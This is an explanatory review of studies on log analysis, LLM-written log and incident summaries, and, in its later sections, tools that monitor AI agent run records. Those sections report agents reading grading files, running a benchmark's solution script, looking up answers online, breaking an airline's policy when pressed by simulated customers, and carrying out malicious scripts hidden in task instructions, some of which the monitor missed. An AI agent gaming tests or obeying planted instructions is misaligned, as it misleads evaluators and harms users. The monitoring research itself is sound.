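In *An Empirical Study of Log Analysis at Microsoft*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 105 employees and interviewed 12 of them. About 65% said they spent more than an hour on logs for each incident. Most searched for keywords (43%) or filtered and counted lines (40%), while 15% read the log line by line. About 77% agreed that other lines often bury the ones related to a failure. The researchers had sent more than 2,000 invitations, so people who struggle with logs may be overrepresented among the 105 who responded.

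In answer to an open question about difficulties, 18 people mentioned missing log lines, 17 mentioned trouble connecting logs from several sources, and 15 mentioned too many lines, which is the only one of these problems that condensing a log helps with.

Microsoft's engineers relied less on template-mining parsers and log anomaly detectors than the research literature might suggest. Three-quarters of the participants worked mostly with structured or semi-structured logs, which already keep some values in separate fields. Developers can also have each logging statement print a template number, so no parser has to infer the template. Microsoft used template-mining parsers mainly for special cases like third-party libraries. Unusual patterns in metrics triggered its alerts, and engineers then turned to the logs, most often to find the cause.

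### What engineers require of a detector

In *Practitioners’ Expectations on Log Anomaly Detection* (2024), Ma, Li and colleagues asked 312 practitioners in 36 countries what would persuade them to use an automatic detector. About 70% would require it to find more than 60% of the real anomalies, and 74% would require more than 60% of its alarms to be real. Roughly four in ten would accept nothing below 80% on either measure.

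Even the lower requirement is hard to meet when faults are rare. To reach 60% precision, the hypothetical detector in the million-session example would have to cut its false alarms from 9,990 to 633 or fewer.

When the researchers described detectors that exceed 80% precision and recall on public datasets, half of the practitioners still would not adopt them. Their main concerns were that the detectors lacked explanations, were difficult to use and might not handle varied logs. The re-tests on time-ordered data suggest that this caution is justified.

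About 85% of practitioners considered it important for a detector to explain why it flagged something, but Ma and colleagues found that only one of the 36 research papers they reviewed from 2014 to 2024 offered such explanations. Invariant mining, which can show an engineer the broken rule, dates from 2010, so it fell outside the review period. Most of the 36 papers also assumed that logs labeled as normal were available, but only 39% of practitioners always have them.

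These are stated preferences, and people may tolerate more or fewer false alarms in practice. The response rate was also low, with 236 valid answers from 9,933 emailed developers. The other 76 answers came through personal contacts. Among the 174 respondents who already used a log tool to find anomalies, 48% were dissatisfied and 19% satisfied. But about three-quarters of these tools relied on keywords, so the complaints are mostly about a method older than the detectors in the research papers.

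Wijesinghe and Hemmati (2023), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software*, tested those detectors on one company's own log, from a small service that handled about a hundred requests a day. With the data in time order, LogAnomaly had an F1 of 0.772 and a recall of 0.846. These imply a precision of about 0.71, which would satisfy practitioners who require 60% but not those who require 80%. DeepLog did almost as well. Searching for words such as "error" and "failure" gave an F1 40% below that of the weakest detector.

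The company's experts sorted the anomalies into four types, two from invalid requests and two from Redis, a data store that the service used as a cache. DeepLog and LogAnomaly found every anomaly of three types, while LogBERT found none of those and only some of the fourth. But LogBERT had the highest F1 of the three on the public HDFS log, so a company that chose its detector by that score would have missed three of the four types in its own service.

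### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many false alarms start to ignore or silence them, a problem known as alert fatigue. The problem is extreme in security teams. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites interviews in which security analysts estimated that about 99% of alarms were false. It also cites researchers who worked as analysts in security teams and described burnout there as a self-reinforcing cycle.

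False alerts also affect teams that monitor software performance. *Lumos* (2020) examined metric-based alerts and found that over 90% of those sent to two teams were false. Filtering them out reduced the time one team set aside for investigations by an estimated 65%. The estimate allowed for engineers investigating several alerts from the same day together.

More accurate statistics would not remove all such alarms, because an event can be unusual without being a problem, like the harmless retry in the backup log. *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (2017) describes a detector for abnormal executable files. Security experts dismissed most of its alerts as false, even though the flagged files met the experts' own definition of an anomaly. The developers then used rules based on expert knowledge to focus on alerts that would interest a security team.

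Engineers can silence a recurring false alarm by adding an exception to the rule behind it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* found that these exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of security rules. An exception added to stop a harmless alarm may later hide a real attack. The developers of invariant mining proposed letting operators suppress a whole type of alarm, which would create the same risk in log detectors.

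How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. F1 weights false and missed alarms equally, and *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026) asked practitioners who work with performance measurements, not logs, whether they agreed with that weighting. They were split, but when they rated each kind of error separately, they worried more about missed alerts. Several pointed out that Mozilla's existing method missed about 42% of the real changes. One participant, however, thought missing a tiny slowdown could be better than spending a lot of time on false alarms.

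### How much time the tools saved

The largest claim of time saved comes from IBM. Gupta, Bhukar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Efficient Large-Scale Log Analysis with LLMs*, describe a tool that IBM's support engineers have used since March 2024 to examine logs that customers send in with a problem. It works in four steps:

1. **Group.** The tool groups the lines by template and picks one line at random from each group.
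2. **Label.** A small language model labels the chosen line with a type of signal, such as error, latency or plain information, and with a fault category, such as network or memory.
3. **Copy.** The tool gives every other line in the group the same labels.
4. **Show.** Engineers receive a table of the chosen lines, with the rarest at the top, and can open the parts of the log that contain a problem line.

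The engineer still has to find the cause. On the backup log, the tool would show one of the four copy lines, so the slow copy would have a one-in-four chance of appearing in the table. In a job that copied 40,000 files, the chance would be one in 40,000.

Over 15 months, the tool processed 2,394 tickets from 70 products, with about a million log lines per ticket. The reported saving of more than 300 hours comes from an optional form at the end of each session, which asked engineers whether the output was useful and how much time it saved: none, 1 to 5 minutes, 6 to 15 minutes, or more than 30 minutes. They answered for 565 tickets, less than a quarter of the total. Gupta and colleagues report that the tool saved 316 hours for the ten products that benefited most.

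That averages 34 minutes per ticket with an answer, or 72 minutes for each of the roughly 264 tickets on which engineers found the tool useful. Since the highest option was "more than 30 minutes", the total depends heavily on how many minutes the researchers counted for it. The engineers were also guessing how long the work would have taken without the tool.

IBM's second figure, savings of $15,444 a month, is hard to reconcile with its first, 316 hours over 15 months. That is about 21 hours a month, so each hour would have to be worth more than $700. The dollar figure must include something else, perhaps an estimate for tickets without feedback.

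Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) measured the time directly, though for a different task, in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*. They recruited 18 security analysts at Google and selected 50 past incidents, including malware infections, phishing and exposed passwords. The analysts summarized investigation tickets in which colleagues had already recorded their findings, so neither the analysts nor the model had to condense raw logs.

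In one part of the study, 15 analysts wrote summaries of incidents, about half from scratch and half by editing a draft from Gemini 1.5 Flash. They took 250 seconds on average with a draft and 310 seconds without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The analysts probably spent much of the time reading unfamiliar tickets, which someone who had worked on the incident would not need to do. A draft might therefore save a larger share of the time in normal work, but the experiment can't confirm this.

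### Workload and satisfaction

In *From Logs to Lessons*, Ekström, Rhedin Stam and colleagues (2026) studied how summaries affect fault finding. Eight practitioners at Volvo Cars investigated five real test failures, with logs ranging from 8 to 727 megabytes. Two people with the same specialty worked separately on each failure, one with the logs and summaries written by GPT-4o, the other with only the logs. Two participants worked on two failures each, once with summaries and once without, making ten sessions in all.

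Participants had up to an hour and then rated the work on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire with scales from 0 to 100. The overall score weights each scale by how much the participant thought it contributed to the workload. These are the median ratings:

| Scale | With summaries | Without summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 63.0 | 58.5 |
| Mental demand | 80 | 70 |
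| Time pressure | 40 | 30 |
| Effort | 65 | 30 |
| Frustration | 20 | 30 |
| Own performance | 70 | 70 |

The summaries did not reduce overall workload, and median effort was more than twice as high with them. But there were only five sessions of each kind, so each median is one person's rating, and a single different answer could change it a lot. Even the lower frustration with summaries is uncertain, because the upper quartile was higher with them than without. The participants were also new to the summaries and had to read them in addition to the log. Experienced users might find them less work.

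The tool splits long logs into chunks and merges the summaries. It also numbers the messages and counts repeats, and the prompt tells the model to cite the number of any message it mentions, so that engineers can check the summary against the original messages. In one example, the summary cites messages 62 and 64, which record the same failed network connection in two logging sessions, 32 times in each. The numbers don't help with an error that the model left out or an event that the program never logged.

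Most participants read the summary at the start and did not return to it once they had opened the log. Some began with the log and needed a reminder that they had a summary. Participants normally filter a log by keywords that fit the failure, but the summaries covered the whole log and included many irrelevant details. Ekström and colleagues offered to generate new summaries from filtered logs, and everyone who accepted found these more useful. Most participants also wanted to refine the summary as they learned more about the fault, for example by asking questions in a chat.

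The model also lacked context that the testers took for granted. Parts of the car are simulated or missing during tests, so the logs contain many errors that testers expect. One participant noticed that the model had presented normal behavior as a fault, and said that someone with less experience might have believed it. The same participant saw no sign that the model took into account what the test was supposed to do.

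At IBM, 47% of the engineers who gave feedback found the tool useful and 53% did not. Gupta and colleagues suggest that dissatisfied users are more likely to respond, but their interviews also revealed practical reasons for the dissatisfaction. Experts felt they could find the relevant files themselves just as quickly. Some log collections of tens of gigabytes slowed the tool down or crashed it. It also worked poorly on disk hardware and mainframe logs, which differed from its training data. Structured data mixed into the text of some logs produced too many templates, which slowed the tool further.

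Analysts at Google were similarly divided, with seven of 13 preferring to start from a model's draft and five preferring to write alone. Those who disliked the drafts mostly objected to the effort of checking facts. One said that correcting a draft with invented details took longer than writing a new summary. Several Volvo participants, by contrast, expected little harm from a bad summary because they could quickly discard it, although they could do this only if they noticed that it was bad.

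For their master's thesis, *LLM-based Log Analysis*, Hailu and Gupta (2026) interviewed practitioners at Bosch about a tool that explains failures in automated software builds. The tool searches the log for known keywords and patterns, compares it with logs from healthy runs, and gives the results to a language model. The practitioners felt that it sped up their investigations and saved them reading, particularly when a failure was complex or unfamiliar. They also worried about invented explanations, relying too much on the tool, and thinking less critically.

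Experts at IBM gained little because they already knew where to look, while practitioners at Bosch valued help with unfamiliar failures. People facing such failures probably gain the most from a summary, but they are also the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

### Did they reach the right conclusion?

Ekström and colleagues do not report how many faults participants in the Volvo study located correctly, so the study does not show whether summaries affected accuracy. They also told participants that finishing was less important than showing how they worked. The equal performance ratings show only that people with and without summaries felt about equally successful.

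IBM did not count the causes that engineers missed while using its tool, but Gupta and colleagues tested the labeling model on human-labeled log lines. On three products that contributed training examples, its average recall across signal types was between 75 and 83%. On a fourth product, new to the model, it was 47%, rising to 66% when the researchers used all their labeled examples from the other products. A set of keyword rules had 20% recall. Most products in daily use are also new to the model, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to its recall in practice.

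An error that the model mislabels as latency still appears among the problem lines, but an engineer may never read one mislabeled as information. At a financial company, the tool reduced 425,000 log lines to 74, and the model labeled 40 of those as information, which the researchers considered safe to ignore at first.

Copying labels within a group adds some errors and removes others. In a test on 662 lines from one product, 21 received the right label only when the model read each line separately, often because a parameter contained the important clue. Another 28 received the right label only through copying.

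The Google study offers the best evidence on correctness, although it covers summaries of finished investigations, not the search for a cause. Analysts compared summaries the model wrote unaided with those colleagues had written at the time of the incident. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%) and the model's in 83 (39%). They noted missing details in the model's summary in 35% of comparisons and errors in 42%, but found errors in the human summary in only 4%.

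Some of the errors would have misled a reader about how serious an incident was. In one case, the model implied that security software had blocked a malicious program before it ran, although the program's first stage had already run. In another, it wrote that a project's owner was improving security, which the ticket did not mention. It also left out a finding of no sign that anyone had used an exposed key. Like the missing checksum in the backup log, this was important information about something that had not happened.

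The human summaries had gaps too, and in 41% of comparisons analysts judged the model's version more complete. The prompt asked for two or three sentences without technical words, which may explain some of the model's omissions. Gemini 1.5 Flash is also far behind current models, so its error rates are a poor estimate of theirs.

The results were much better when analysts edited the drafts. They made at least minor factual corrections to 59% of the drafts and changed about a quarter of the text in a typical one. Two other analysts then compared 75 edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 77% of comparisons and the original in 11%, and judged the two about equal in another 11%.

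This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the drafts. The original writers may have been under time pressure during real incidents, while the participants knew that researchers were studying their summaries. Comparing the edited drafts with the summaries that participants wrote from scratch in the same experiment would have been fairer. Five of the 13 participants expected better summaries when starting from a draft, five expected better ones when writing from scratch, and three saw no difference.

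Kramer and colleagues warn that tired analysts may overlook errors in a draft and suggest that teams regularly check a sample of finished summaries. Software may not be able to do this checking. At Bosch, Hailu and Gupta had language models grade the log tool's output, and the grades agreed only weakly with the practitioners' ratings. The practitioners cared most about whether the tool identified the exact cause and helped them debug.

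Writing a summary can reveal gaps in an investigation. One Google analyst valued the task because it made them step back from the details and check that the investigation had followed every lead and answered its original questions. An analyst who only corrects the facts in a model's draft may skip that check.

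## Similar methods applied to the run records of AI agents, 2025 and 2026

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, for example by running commands, editing files or searching the web. A trajectory is the record of one run. Each step usually contains the model's stated reasoning, the action it chose (often a tool call, such as a shell command) and the result. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) compares trajectories to the execution traces programmers use to debug ordinary software.

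People who read trajectories have much the same problem as people who read logs. They often start after something has gone wrong, and according to Huo and colleagues, a long task can produce over 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. An early mistake may have no visible effect until many steps later, and an agent can fail without printing an error. The volume is also large. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times to compare nine models on nine benchmarks, using over 2.5 billion tokens in model calls, or about 115,000 per run.

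### How trajectories differ from logs

Log parsing works because all lines from one logging statement share a template. In a trajectory, only the timestamps, tool names and links between steps are that regular. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, that a trajectory's contents are largely unstructured because they depend on the task. A parser like Drain could still find templates in a tool's error messages, but hardly in sentences that a model writes anew in each run.

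Agents also lack a stable normal behavior. According to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), detectors like DeepLog need good logs, stable parsing, a workload that doesn't shift too much, and templates that change more slowly than the detector can learn them. An agent, however, may get a new task in every run. In *Taxi*, Dar (2026) measured how much the task affects behavior by having four models each check the same 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between two different models' behavior on the same warning was 0.58. For one model on two different warnings it was 0.29, barely above the 0.23 for unrelated runs. An agent's behavior on earlier tasks is therefore a poor guide to what it should do on the next one.

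The agent also produces much of its own record. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentSpy* that the smallest unit in a trajectory is a single action. If an agent runs a script, the trajectory contains the command and whatever the script printed, but not the files it opened or the servers it contacted. Some providers also encrypt the model's reasoning. If an agent ran the seven-line backup job through a script that printed nothing, the trajectory might contain only the script's name and a success code, so a summary of it could not mention the missing checksum or the slow copy.

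### Trace standards and action graphs

Comparing trajectories from different agents requires a common record format. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, now has conventions for model and tool calls. It stores each operation as a "span" linked to the operation that started it. A program can follow these links to collect all the operations in one run, whereas the log researchers of 2009 had to search for identifiers such as block numbers.

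Wang and colleagues found that tools that convert trajectories to one format rely on separate rules for each source, and that two records of the same type may still represent different things. Log analysts have the same problem with severity levels, because one module may log as WARN what another logs as INFO.

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) presents Graphectory, which turns a trajectory, the record of an agent's run, into a graph. Each distinct action becomes a node. One kind of edge records the order of the agent's actions, with step numbers, and the other records how the agent moved around the problem, for instance through a program's files. A repeated action leads back to an existing node, so an agent that keeps trying the same thing produces a visible loop. A shorter text version, called Langutory, makes it easier to compare many runs.

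Graphectory keeps the order of events, which template counts lose. But it leaves out the model's reasoning, because its developers found reasoning steps hard to tell apart and thought generic nodes for them would only enlarge the graph. An engineer therefore needs the original trajectory to learn why the agent acted as it did. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) describes an interactive tool that displays these graphs and summarizes how often agents across a collection of runs move from one phase of work to another, such as from changing code to testing it.

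### Searching thousands of runs with rubrics

Kapoor and colleagues described in words the behavior they were looking for, rather than defining normal behavior, and had a language model search for it using a tool called Docent. They analyzed 2,184 trajectories from four benchmarks. For each question, they wrote a rubric, a set of criteria for flagging a run, refined it until it amounted to a decision tree, and had GPT-5 apply it. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, one rubric flagged any run in which the agent failed at the same navigation step at least twice in a row without changing its approach.

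The search found agents that had looked up benchmark answers online and others that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. It also found a serious bug in the official agent for TAU-bench, a simulated airline help desk. The worked examples this agent gives the model to imitate included tasks from the test itself. The researchers had already spent about $1,000 on these runs and had to discard the results. A detector for unusual runs would probably have missed the bug, because it affected every run with that agent.

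For three of the benchmarks, the researchers compared how often Docent flagged failed and successful runs:

| Problem flagged | AssistantBench: failed / successful | SciCode: failed / successful | CORE-Bench: failed / successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an instruction | 67% / 45% | 11% / 0% | 63% / 28% |
| Failed to use a tool properly | 32% / 25% | 98% / 100% | 90% / 84% |
| Met an obstacle in the environment | 56% / 2% | 44% / 28% | 40% / 11% |

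Tool errors occurred in nearly every run on SciCode and CORE-Bench, so they are as poor a sign of failure there as the word "Exception" is in HDFS logs. The large gap for obstacles on AssistantBench comes partly from the rubric, which flagged only runs that ended without a final answer, and such runs can hardly succeed.

To test Docent itself, people checked a sample of the runs it had flagged:

| Benchmark | Behavior | Flagged runs checked | Precision |
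|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Violated an instruction | 49 | 0.87 |
| CORE-Bench | Verified its own results | 31 | 1.00 |
| TAU-bench | Violated an instruction | 36 | 0.94 |

Kapoor and colleagues did not check the runs that Docent left unflagged. They explain that misses are much harder to check because many runs are long and complex. Docent's recall is therefore unknown, and the percentages in the first table could be too low. On one rubric, a second model largely agreed with GPT-5, but two models can miss the same problems.

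### The argument that evaluations need log analysis

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, May 2026), by several of the same researchers, goes further and argues that a pass rate alone can't support a decision to deploy an agent. An agent may pass by finding the answer online, or pass despite doing something harmful. It may also fail because the test is broken.

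Their main example is again TAU-bench's airline test, with 13 agents and a different setup. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which more capable agents did relatively worse. They used these to develop a rubric, had language models judge whether failed answers should have counted as correct, and checked the results by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had official answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

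Without these tasks, the average chance that an agent would solve a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that agents had scored below 2% on the removed tasks, so removing them was justified only if they were flawed and not just hard. The manual check supports the view that they were flawed, as does a separate study that found many of the same flaws. But the researchers looked for correct answers that the benchmark had marked wrong, which would not reveal tasks that were too easy.

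Trajectories also showed differences between agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well on the remaining tasks, but simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy about four times as often.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that building better benchmarks is not enough, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. A stronger objection is that a language model that grades trajectories may be as unreliable as the agents it grades. They reply that finding one specific behavior in a given text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. The precision figures for Docent support this reply on false alarms, but they don't measure omissions, which were a common fault in the model-written summaries that security analysts at Google reviewed.

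Omissions would be easier to measure if people followed the paper's advice and labeled a balanced sample of flagged and unflagged runs, preferably ones that nobody used to develop the rubric. For rare and dangerous actions, such as deleting a database, the paper advises evaluators to focus on avoiding misses, since they can easily check a few false alarms by hand.

### Taxi: sorting steps instead of reading runs

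Having a large model read every trajectory is expensive. Taxi, which Dar built at the security company Rival, avoids this by sorting single steps into categories, much as a log parser sorts lines into templates. It consists of three layers: a shared database, a set of tools that work on it, and written instructions that tell an AI agent how to use the tools for a particular job. Together they serve four purposes:

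1. **Store.** A database holds every step of every run in full, along with a vector that represents its meaning.
2. **Sort.** Taxi arranges the steps in a tree of categories. It can assign a step to the nearest cluster of vectors, match it against regular expressions, or ask a small "decision model" that picks from a list of descriptions and gives probabilities but writes no text. The last option is still experimental.
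3. **Query.** Engineers, or agents working for them, search and count steps with SQL, the standard language for databases.
4. **Watch.** Once engineers understand a bug, they can write a check that looks for it in new runs. An agent can also write regular reports on surprising behavior.

The regular expressions revive the method that log parsers were meant to replace. Dar argues that they suit agents because tool names, error messages and command formats repeat so often. They still have their old weakness, since a step that matches no pattern gets no category.

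A language model reads a few steps from each cluster and names the cluster. In the simple version, it reads steps near the cluster's center, so a general label can hide an unusual step, as "Copied file \* in \* ms" hid the slow copy. In a more careful version, an agent also examines the steps farthest from the center and splits clusters that mix different activities.

The 2,737 security warnings come from SastBench, a benchmark in which agents decide whether each warning is justified. The four models produced 10,515 runs with 87,140 steps. A simple query showed that all four were wrong about 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors were independent. Another search traced 265 of the shared errors to a single code repository. The benchmark labels only 5% of that repository's warnings as real flaws, while the agents judged 58% to be real. The code they cited looks exploitable,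 so some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong. Without this repository, the agents still shared 309 errors, compared with an expected 65.

The decision model helped answer questions that a keyword search can't. A search for "sanitized", for example, also finds sentences about input that was not sanitized well enough. Dar used the decision model to check, for 1,546 verdicts of "vulnerable", whether the agent had shown how an attacker could reach the code. The verdict was right 18% of the time when the agent had shown this and 9% of the time when it had not.

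Rival's users found five problems through Taxi's clusters. In one, a search tool wrongly reported "no matches" for valid patterns. The agents tried something else and often finished their task, so no single run looked broken. But the cluster of failed searches was large and uniform. In another, a revoked API token (the key that lets a program use an outside service) had caused failures in many unrelated runs. A tool that highlights rare lines would have ranked these steps low because they were common.

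These cases are anecdotes from the company that built the tool, and Dar reports no precision or recall for Taxi's clusters or for the decision model. The SastBench runs were also unusually uniform for agent runs, since all had the same kind of task, the same tools and a limit of 20 steps.

### AgentSpy: recording from outside the agent

Taxi and Docent can only find what the trajectory contains. AgentSpy runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the system calls made by the agent and by every program it starts. System calls are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a server. In one run, the agent's trajectory contained a single piece of code to look up seven article titles, and AgentSpy recorded 35 connections to the lookup service from that step.

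For each run, AgentSpy counts how often the agent ran each command, opened each file and contacted each server. This is essentially the 2009 count vector, with files and commands in place of templates. System calls provide the fixed vocabulary that free text lacks, because a file has the same name in every run, however the agent describes its work.

To compare two runs, AgentSpy divides each count by the total for its type (commands, files or servers), which gives a proportion p. It then calculates, for each type:

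similarity = Σ min(p₁, p₂) / Σ max(p₁, p₂)

The sums cover every resource that appears in either run, and the final score is the average over the three types. If one run contacts two servers 10 and 2 times and another contacts them 20 and 4 times, their similarity for servers is 1. An agent that did everything twice would therefore look normal. The counts also leave out order and duration. For the backup job, they could show that nothing had read the copied files back to verify them, but not that one copy took nine seconds.

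Bühler and colleagues ran three models on 77 tasks, three times each. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more similar to each other than a group that included runs of another task. This was a fairly easy test, because they chose the other task to be as different as possible. Runs of the same task by the same model still varied considerably, with an average similarity of 0.60 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

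Two of the researchers then inspected 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the benchmark's tests. They found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of them. In six, all with the same model, the agent read the files used for grading. In 15, it reached the result without the guidance supplied with the task, and in two of these it ran the benchmark's own solution script. The two researchers agreed almost completely, but some of their labels are debatable. For example, they counted a web search during a citation check as unrelated, although the agent searched the web only after other lookups failed.

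AgentSpy can also raise alarms, using fixed rules such as "the agent must never open a private key". To test this, the researchers hid malicious scripts in the instructions for five tasks and ran each task five times with the attack and five times without. The agent carried out the attack in 18 runs, and AgentSpy detected 14 of them, a recall of 0.78. It raised no alarm in the other 32 runs, so its precision was 1.00.

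The benchmark leaves a marker file whenever an attack runs, so this test could measure missed attacks, which the check of Docent did not. All four misses were the same attack, which added a malicious address to a project's settings without contacting it, so no rule applied. The 32 clean runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent. At that rate, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare.

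System calls don't record an agent's intentions either, so when the two inspectors could not tell why an agent had done something, they went back to its trajectory.

### Have anomaly detectors worked on agents?

Researchers have borrowed clustering, counting and regular expressions from log analysis with few changes. Bühler and colleagues cite template extraction and log anomaly detection as earlier ways to reduce low-level records to comparable units. The main change researchers have made is to replace templates with tool names, clusters based on meaning, or system calls. In Docent, written rubrics also replace a learned model of normal behavior.

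*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of a detector that learns normal behavior. Its program learns from normal runs which tools an agent calls and in what order, allowing for tools whose order can vary. It first checks whether a new run fits this structure, then whether its content makes sense. For example, an agent that directs patients to hospital departments normally analyzes their symptoms first. The program flags a run that skips this step or one that sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

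Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on two workflows, one in healthcare and one in corporate purchasing, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. The F1 scores were 0.93 and 0.96. The idea behind DeepLog can therefore work for agents that follow a narrow procedure with a fixed set of tools. But the researchers constructed the abnormal runs to break either the order or the sense of a run, the two things TraceAegis checks. Anomalies also made up 19% of the data, far more than most companies would encounter.

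Judging by the SastBench runs, the task seems much harder with freer agents. Dar sorted the steps in these runs into 29 behaviors and measured how well one predicts the next. Knowing the current behavior reduced the uncertainty about the next from 4.2 bits to 3.3, the equivalent of choosing among ten equally likely options. Also knowing the previous behavior reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits. HDFS also has 29 templates, but DeepLog's first five guesses included the right one for 99.8% of normal lines, which corresponds to an uncertainty of at most about 2.4 bits. Because the order of the agents' steps helps so little in predicting the next one, a detector like DeepLog would have to accept many more guesses or raise many more false alarms.

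Dar also looked at the runs that were least likely given each agent's usual transitions. They mostly involved unusual files, such as tests and templates, and most ended with the agent correctly dismissing the warning. Like the harmless retry in the backup log, these runs were rare but not a sign of failure, so Dar uses rarity only to choose which runs to read. The runs that hit the step limit, another unusual group, contained two to three times the usual share of searches for where code was defined, which suggested a fix to the search tool.

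Wang and colleagues cover nine studies of anomaly detection in agent runs. Six use language models to judge behavior in context, and three use measurable signals, such as repeated calls that suggest an agent is stuck.

### Enough evidence for the question

Wang and colleagues conclude that a detailed record can still lack necessary information. Agent logs usually include inputs, outputs and timing, but less often include the agent's reasoning or permissions. A record may show how an agent deleted a file without showing whether it was allowed to. Later analysis cannot recover information that nobody recorded, so the survey recommends deciding first which questions people will need to answer from the record.

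Many of the methods in the survey shorten a trajectory or narrow the list of suspects before a model makes its judgment, and if they drop the decisive step, the model can't find it. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with a small selection and restoring excluded records when later findings contradict the current explanation. They also want tools to distinguish what an agent recorded from what a tool inferred. For example, Watson, one of the systems they describe, reconstructs an agent's probable reasoning from its inputs and outputs. This reconstruction may help a reader, but it isn't the agent's own record. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* similarly considers log summaries unsafe to act on unless readers can trace them to log lines and timestamps.

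Flagging a run as unusual requires less evidence than naming the step that made it fail. Most methods in the survey infer the cause from the record alone. This can identify a step that plausibly caused the failure, but it can't show that changing that step would have changed the result. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis has this limit.

With agents, researchers can sometimes test the suspicion directly. DoVer, another system in the survey, edits the suspected message or plan and reruns the rest of the task, which operators can seldom do with an outage. The method doesn't work when an agent's actions can't be undone, and it can be expensive. Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so a single successful rerun proves little unless researchers also repeat the unedited version and it keeps failing.
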